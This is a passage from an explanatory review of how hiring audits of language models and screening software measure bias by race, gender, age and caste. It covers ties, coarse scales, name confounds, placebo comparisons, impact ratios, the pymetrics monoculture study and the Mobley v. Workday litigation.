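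Applicant order had a clearer effect. Each ranking contained four applications of different quality, and each race appeared equally often in each position in the prompt and at each quality level. The first applicant in the prompt gained an average of 0.11 places in the ranking, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The interval for the difference between the two includes zero, so order may not matter more than demographics.

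The paper's title, which says that the audit decides the verdict, overstates this evidence. Rewording the prompt made no detectable difference, and neither did having the models submit their answers through a software function instead of text.

### Ties and coarse scales

Ties can hide a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed equal ranks, and the models tied every set of four applications that were identical except for names signalling different races. The models also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may not reflect fair treatment by race. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described 89% of the rankings as a fairness or bias test, whether the applications differed by race or by a minor detail. The ties could therefore come from the identical qualifications or from recognising a test, and they do not show how a model would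 rank applicants whose qualifications differ.

Rounding on a coarse scale also produces ties. Suppose a model's underlying score for the science teacher is 0.05 points higher under the name Emily Walsh than under Lakisha Washington, but the model must answer in whole numbers from 1 to 5. Scores of 3.85 and 3.80 both round to 4, so the gap disappears, while scores of 3.52 and 3.47 round to 4 and 3, which makes the gap look 20 times as large as it is.

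Across many varied résumés, about one pair in 20 crosses a rounding boundary, so the average gap is close to the true 0.05 points. With only 12 résumés, probably no pair crosses and the measured gap is zero. If only one pair crosses, the measured gap is 1 ÷ 12 = 0.083 points.

Roy and colleagues tested how much coarse scales miss by removing three required qualifications from a résumé for each of the 14 jobs. The result should then have gotten worse, and the table shows how often it did.

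| Model | Yes or no | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 71% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 93% | 100% |

Nemotron's yes-or-no decisions changed for only two of the 14 jobs. A format that misses three absent qualifications is unlikely to detect a slight preference for one group. An auditor can use a finer scale and report the share of ties, so readers can tell whether the gap is small or the format was too coarse to show it.

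### What else a name suggests

Even without noise, a gap between two sets of names may reflect social class rather than race or gender, because parents with different incomes and levels of education tend to choose different names. If the Black names in an audit sound more working-class than the White names, a model that penalises applicants with working-class names will seem to penalise applicants for being Black.

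Names suggest age because they go in and out of fashion. Gerszberg and colleagues used the most popular American baby names of the 2000s. The men's names include Michael, William and James, which have been common for generations, while the women's include Madison and Brianna, which became popular much later. A model might therefore treat the women as younger on average, which could affect the salary it proposes.

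A Hispanic or Asian name may also suggest that the applicant is an immigrant. A model could then penalize the applicant for presumed problems with English or the right to work, and someone born in the country with the same name would receive the same penalty. Vohra and Ravikiran took their names from a database that also records how foreign each name seems to people, but they acknowledge that their design cannot separate race from social class.

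Individual names can have their own effects on scores, which matter most when an audit uses only a few names. Roy and colleagues compared Indian surnames from Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have constitutional protection, with other surnames. They found no significant difference overall, but the scores for some pairs of names differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B scored a weakened software résumé at 55 for "Pooja Nadar" and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy". DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored a surgeon's résumé at 30 for "Rahul Damor" and 70 for "Rahul Tiwari". The surname from the protected groups received the lower score in both pairs, but the researchers also found large differences in the other direction.

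They chose these examples after seeing the scores. With 80 versions of each résumé and four models, a few extreme pairs would appear even if surnames had no effect. A researcher who used only one name per group could mistake such a pair for evidence of caste discrimination.

Researchers can limit the influence of individual names by using many names per group and, where possible, matching the groups on other associations. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 names, five for each combination of race and gender, and leaving out any one name changed no main result by more than 0.02 standard deviations. Hoffstedde and colleagues gave every candidate the surname Sato, the most common in Japan. They also adjusted for the length of first names, because women's names in Japan tend to be shorter than men's.

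### The choice of résumés

A name may change a model's output on one résumé but not on another. Suppose the model's racial gap varies between résumés with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but averages zero over all the résumés it might receive. An audit of 12 résumés will estimate that average with a standard error of 0.2 ÷ √12 = 0.058 points. More names or repeated runs will not reduce that error, because they only measure the same 12 résumés more precisely.

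Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 hiring applications and found a racial gap of 0.047 points. If the gap varied between applications with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the average across 12 applications would have a standard error of about 0.058 points, which is larger than the gap they found. The 0.2 is hypothetical, however, and leaving out any one application changed none of their main results by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

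Gao and colleagues' bootstrap resamples job advertisements. To account for uncertainty from the choice of résumés, an auditor can resample résumés instead, keeping all versions of each one together.

The way researchers build résumés can also create a preference unrelated to the candidate's group. *Minimal But Conditional* found that most of the apparent preference for experienced candidates came from how the résumés were built, not from bias against an age group. Vohra and Ravikiran's false gap of 0.32 points similarly came from a fixed schedule for assigning names to applications.

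### Placebo comparisons

In a placebo comparison, the researcher runs the whole audit on two sets of names from the same group. For example, they might label five White women's names "group A" and five other White women's names "group B", then use the same prompts, résumés and calculation as in the real audit. The two sets don't differ in race or gender, so any gap comes from noise, order or the particular names. If the placebo gap is 0.2 points, a 0.2-point gap between Black and White names is weak evidence of racial bias.

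One placebo gap could be unusually large or small by chance, so many are better than one. Ten names can form two sets of five in 126 ways, which gives 126 placebo gaps from the same scores. If the gap between five Black names and five White names is larger than nearly all the placebo gaps, the choice of names is unlikely to explain it.

Hoffstedde and colleagues' identical prompts worked as a placebo for variation between repeated runs, but not for variation from the choice of names, since they contained no names. Vohra and Ravikiran included placebo rankings in which all four applicants had names from the same group. These helped to expose a fault in another of their measures, in which they asked the models to choose the purpose of a request from a list and the list itself suggested the answer. Although the placebo rankings contained no difference in race or gender to test, the models called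 74% of them fairness tests when choosing from the list, compared with 5% when answering in their own words.

An audit also needs to be tested on a known gap, because a placebo gap of zero does not prove that it could detect a real bias. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to their triage rankings. They estimated an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48, one of 0.25 as 0.19, and one of 0.10 as 0.08. The interval for the last estimate included zero, so rankings of that kind could miss a bias of that size.

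Placebo names also cannot rule out social class as the cause of a racial gap, because both sets come from one group and may suggest the same class. To test for class, a researcher can compare White names that suggest a wealthy background with White names that suggest a poor one. If the gap between these two sets is as large as the one between Black and White names, class could explain the racial gap.

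## When a small gap is evidence of unfair treatment

Suppose an audit passes all of these tests and still finds that a model scores the science teacher 0.05 points higher as Emily Walsh than as Lakisha Washington. The argument that this is evidence of unfair treatment has five premises:

1. The gap is not noise.
2. The applicant's group causes it.
3. It changes who advances.
4. It occurs in systems that employers use.
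5. A difference of this kind is wrong or unlawful.

The audit mainly supports the first two premises. The other three depend on how employers set their cut-offs, what software they use, and what law and ethics require, so someone can accept every number in an audit and still reject the conclusion.

### Whether the gap is real and comes from the group

A large audit with placebo comparisons can answer the obvious objection to the first premise, that reruns, wording or a few unusual names can produce a gap of 0.05 points. To check whether their result depended on the set-up, Gaebler and colleagues also reworded their prompt four times by having GPT-4 translate it into another language and back, and replaced the racially diverse Texas school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. They ran these checks only on GPT-3.5, which still rated women and minority applicants slightly higher.

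Their results also show why a comparison of real applicants cannot replace matched pairs. They counted an applicant as selected if GPT-3.5's hiring rating reached a cut-off, and tried cut-offs of 3, 4 and 5. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants at a cut-off of 5 and worse at 4, and the groups were nearly equal at 3. The estimates were imprecise with 801 applicants, and even precise estimates could not have separated the model's bias from differences in qualifications.

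Matched pairs remove differences in qualifications, but the model may still be responding to the social class a name suggests rather than to race. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, respond that if a name is closely tied to a group, penalizing the name disadvantages the group. Their argument supports only the weaker charge that the model harms a racial group, not that it treats people differently because of their race. American law has separate rules for the two.

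Gaebler and colleagues also tested their warning that an audit of names can miss bias. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious hints of race and gender from the real applications, the impact ratios barely changed. Both were still fairly predictable from the remaining text.

Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, is one of the plaintiffs suing Workday, an American maker of hiring software. Her case rests on "proxy indicators", or indirect hints, according to CXM (2026). HR Dive (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege Workday's tools use information such as employment gaps and medical leave, which can correlate with illness. An audit that changed only names would not detect any effect of this information.

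### How a small gap changes who advances

A gap of 0.05 points can matter for candidates close to a strict cut-off, where a slightly lower score can mean rejection. Most candidates clear or miss the cut-off by much more than that.

Suppose the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The gap is then 0.05 ÷ 0.3 = 0.167 standard deviations. If 10% of the favoured group advance, the cut-off is 1.282 standard deviations above that group's average. The same cut-off is 1.282 + 0.167 = 1.449 standard deviations above the other group's average, so only 7.4% of that group advance. The table repeats the calculation for other cut-offs.

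| Favoured group advanced | Other group advanced | Gap in points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.8% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 43.4% | 6.6 | 0.87 |
| 25% | 20.0% | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 7.4% | 2.6 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.4 | 0.63 |

The same bias does proportionally more harm in occupations with many applicants per opening. If a hospital short of nurses advances half of the favoured applicants, the other group's chances of advancing are 13% lower, compared with 26% lower at a software firm that advances only a tenth. The effect would be much smaller with the gap of 0.04 standard deviations that Vohra and Ravikiran found. A cut-off that advances 10% of the favoured group would then advance 9.3% of the other, an impact ratio of 0.93.

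Another objection is that employers may never see a precise score. Workday's Candidate Skills Match tool rates the fit between an applicant's skills and the job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to a court order in *Mobley v. Workday Inc*. With such a tool, a slight penalty changes the rating only for applicants near a boundary between categories, and a recruiter may still interview someone rated "fair".

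The calculation allows for the first point, since a cut-off is a boundary between two categories. The second point limits what a score gap can show. *Automating inequality?* reports a pass rate 4.8 percentage points lower for women in the most male-dominated occupations, but that figure also describes only the screening stage, not what a recruiter would do next.

### Evidence from a tool that employers used

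An employer can object that its system differs from the one in the audit. Gaebler and colleagues accept much of this objection. They warn that their results may not apply to other tasks or other groups of applicants, and recommend a separate audit for each use.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real hiring. Its data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers in 11 industries. Software from one company, pymetrics, screened all the applications between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and pymetrics scored their play. The software was not a language model and did not read résumés.

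For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had no data on the employers' final decisions, so they assume the rest were rejected because a position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to read. They cite earlier research in which recruiters with fewer applications shortlisted 18% to 31% of applicants ranked in the bottom half.

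The company's earlier analysis pooled all applications and found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny under American rules. The new study repeats the calculation for each position and gets a different result, though it does not dispute the company's arithmetic, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
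|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Impact ratio against White applicants (58.3% recommended) | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the top group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

A position counts as having adverse impact only if its impact ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. The percentages in the table include a correction for testing hundreds of positions. Without this correction, 17.6% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants.

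Grouping the positions by occupation also hid most of the problem. Among computing and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the warning line of 0.8, but 16.7% of the individual positions had adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering fell below the line as a group, with ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants (eight positions) and 0.79 for Asian applicants (ten positions). The study has no separate results for healthcare or teaching, and more than half of the positions had no occupation code, so it provides little evidence about which occupations are worst.

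Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary of their study, says these tools increase racial bias. The study does not establish this because it has no data on whom the same employers would have chosen without the software.

This study supports the third and fourth premises, because employers used the tool and it sorted real applicants. It does not support the second, because the applicants were not matched in pairs and the researchers had no independent measure of how qualified they were or how well the games predicted performance. Most applicants also did not report their race. Audits of language models have the opposite strengths and weaknesses, but the two kinds of evidence cannot simply be combined, because a disparity in game scores does not show that a résumé screener built on a language model has one.

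### When many employers share a model

A small gap does less harm if an applicant rejected by one employer has a fresh chance with the next. That chance may shrink if the employers use the same software. Among pymetrics applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than independent decisions would produce. In Kline and colleagues' experiment on human employers, by contrast, the share of applicants rejected by every employer was about what independent decisions would produce.

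Pymetrics' decisions about the same applicant were not independent, partly because it reused an applicant's game results for 330 days and some employers shared the same model. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 495 models on 939 applicants, and every applicant would have been recommended by at least 52 of them. But applicants would have had to apply for about 25 related positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

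In September 2026, Bone and colleagues tested ten open language models for shared bias, both before and after post-training, on 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. For each occupation, they made ten job vacancies with two candidate profiles each, and changed one candidate's name and graduation year to signal race, gender and age. Each model chose which candidate to call back. The researchers counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time.

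| Share of candidates excluded | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

The rise from 5.6% to 17.3% is not necessarily harmful. If all ten models judged perfectly and one candidate in each pair was better, the models would always agree and about half of the candidates would count as excluded. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the rise to the models judging qualifications better. Qualifications explained 9.3% of the variation in callback rates before post-training and 16.5% after it.

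The differences between groups are better evidence of unfairness, because every group had the same underlying profiles. After post-training, 20.1% of older candidates were shut out by nearly every model, compared with 14.5% of younger ones, which made older candidates 39% more likely to be shut out. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates after post-training, whereas the average shift towards Black candidates disappeared when the researchers left out two models.

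However, the profiles did not fully isolate the effect of age. An older candidate had graduated earlier but otherwise had the same profile, so a model might have rated that person lower for having achieved less relative to the length of their career. The models were also given short profiles instead of full résumés, and they had to choose one of two people, which tends to enlarge a preference.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes the idea that rejection by one firm means rejection by all. If firms with the same ranking hire one after another, each takes the best remaining candidate, so someone the first firm passed over may be at the top of the list for the third. This argument holds when employers must fill a place from the people available. It does not hold when the software applies a fixed cut-off, as pymetrics did, because a candidate below the cut-off stays below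 it however many others find jobs.

### Disparate treatment and adverse impact

The fifth premise depends on the kind of discrimination involved. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, and it has no minimum size. An employer who rejects one applicant for being Black cannot defend the decision by showing that the average gap across all applicants is small.

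A gap between matched pairs looks like disparate treatment because only the name differs. But disparate treatment in American law involves intent, and an employer that buys a screening tool may not know how names affect its output. In July 2024, the court in the Workday case dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). An employer that keeps using its tool unchanged after reading an audit of it would find it harder to claim it didn't know.

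Adverse impact requires no intent, but its size matters. American regulators have traditionally used the four-fifths rule, under which an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues combine it with a significance test:

z = (difference between the two selection rates) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here, p is the selection rate of both groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. The difference is significant if z is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96.

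In the earlier example, the strict cut-off admits 10% of one group and 7.4% of the other. The impact ratio of 0.74 is below the line, so it meets the first condition. With 200 applicants from each group, however, z is only 0.9, and it takes about 890 from each group for the difference to become significant. The lenient cut-off admits 50% and 43%, a ratio of 0.87, which doesn't meet the first condition however many people apply. The same model can therefore violate the rule at a large, selective employer but not at a small or less selective one.

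Even a clear adverse impact does not settle a case. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, a University of Miami law review article, sets out the steps. The plaintiff must first identify a specific practice that is neutral on its face and has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt another practice that would have met its needs without that effect.

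An employer would struggle to justify a preference for certain names as a business necessity, because a name reveals nothing about skill. The employer could more plausibly defend the screening tool as a whole. The plaintiff might then propose deleting names before screening. Deleting names almost eliminated the gap in Hoffstedde and colleagues' matched pairs, but Gaebler and colleagues found that it barely changed the impact ratios among real applicants. An employer could remove the bias an audit measures and still have an adverse impact.

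### What the rules currently require

The main rules differ in the level at which they compare groups, and this can decide whether anyone finds a disparity.

| Rule or case | Position in late 2026 | Level of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| US federal guidelines on selection | Federal agencies no longer enforce adverse impact, but private plaintiffs can sue | Each job |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Requires a yearly published audit, but no action on the result | Whole tool, with positions and even employers pooled |
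| EU AI Act | Classes hiring systems as high-risk | Whole system, with no set ratio or grouping |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | No decision yet on whether the software discriminated | In dispute |

In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact, the legal theory behind adverse-impact claims. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC had earlier supported the plaintiff against Workday, citing guidance on AI and adverse impact that has since been deleted. The order does not bind private plaintiffs. Gerald Maatman, an employment lawyer quoted by CXM, describes the theory as "alive and well" in private lawsuits.

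Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to Gaebler and colleagues, it imposes no duty to act on a disparity and lets employers decide whether it covers them. Employers published only 19 audits in its first six months. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found weaknesses in enforcement.

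The city's guidance also allows a vendor to give the auditor data from many employers, and its sample calculation appears to merge all of it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors report each position separately. This is difficult for small employers, because 50 applicants for a position are rarely enough to produce a significant result.

The EU's AI Act covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so a language model that scores résumés would normally count as high-risk. High-risk systems are subject to duties such as quality management, which Gaebler and colleagues compare to a kind of audit. Most of these duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so it does not specify how small a gap can be and still be evidence of unfair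 treatment, or whether to measure the gap by position.

### The Workday case

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from companies that used its software. Some rejections came within hours, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. The plaintiffs argue that this speed suggests automatic screening, and that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, could have indicated his race. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications and do not use protected characteristics.

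The court allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 it provisionally let people over 40 join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 did. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age-discrimination law. That July she denied Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September the plaintiffs asked to bring their race, sex, age and disability discrimination claims as a class action.

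In its two latest filings, made on November 10, 2026, Workday mostly disputes the third and fourth premises. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the age claim, and that recruiters at each employer made the decisions. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

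Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence either way, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. A useful comparison would need the success rate in each group of employers, adjusted for differences in jobs and applicants.

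A central question in the case is whether to compare applicants across employers or job by job. The plaintiffs want to challenge the software on behalf of applicants to many employers. Workday replies that three features are involved, that customers configure them separately, and that a court would have to examine its role in each job. If the judge agrees, applicants may have to bring individual claims, and few could collect enough data on one position to show a significant disparity. She is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

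### Gaps that favour historically disadvantaged groups

Most of the newer models in the name-based audits favour women, and many favour Black applicants. People who agree on the first four premises may still disagree about whether such a gap is unfair.

One view is that unequal treatment is wrong in either direction. A man who misses an interview because of his name has been judged on something irrelevant to the job, just as a woman would have been. American employment law protects both. The impact ratio also applies in either direction, since it compares every group with whichever group has the highest rate. In the pymetrics data, about 0.5% of positions had adverse impact on White applicants. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that Gaebler's team cautions against treating these gaps as a "fairness fix". The gaps may instead be an overcorrection from post-training.

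The other view is that a preference at one stage can offset a bias at another. Black applicants received about 9% fewer contacts in Kline and colleagues' experiment on human employers, and about 9% more selections from Wang, Shen and Thaler's post-trained models. If such a model screened applicants first and human recruiters then treated those who passed as they do now, the two effects would nearly cancel:

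1.09 × 0.91 = 0.99

On this view, making the model neutral would leave Black applicants facing the full penalty from human decision-makers, so an auditor who looks only at the model could recommend a change that makes the overall hiring process less equal.

The calculation is only an illustration, because the models had to pick one of two candidates and the employers did not. It also assumes that the human bias remains, but an employer that replaces its first human screening with a model may remove the bias that the model's preference would offset. Human bias varies widely between employers, while a model's preference would be similar at all of them, so it would correct too little at some firms and too much at others.

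No one chose the size of the preference to serve as a counterweight. It could change with the next version of the model, and it does not extend to every disadvantaged group, since post-trained models have penalised older and disabled candidates. An employer that wanted to rely on it would need to measure selection rates for each position at every stage from application to job offer, and would still have to defend the unequal treatment during screening.
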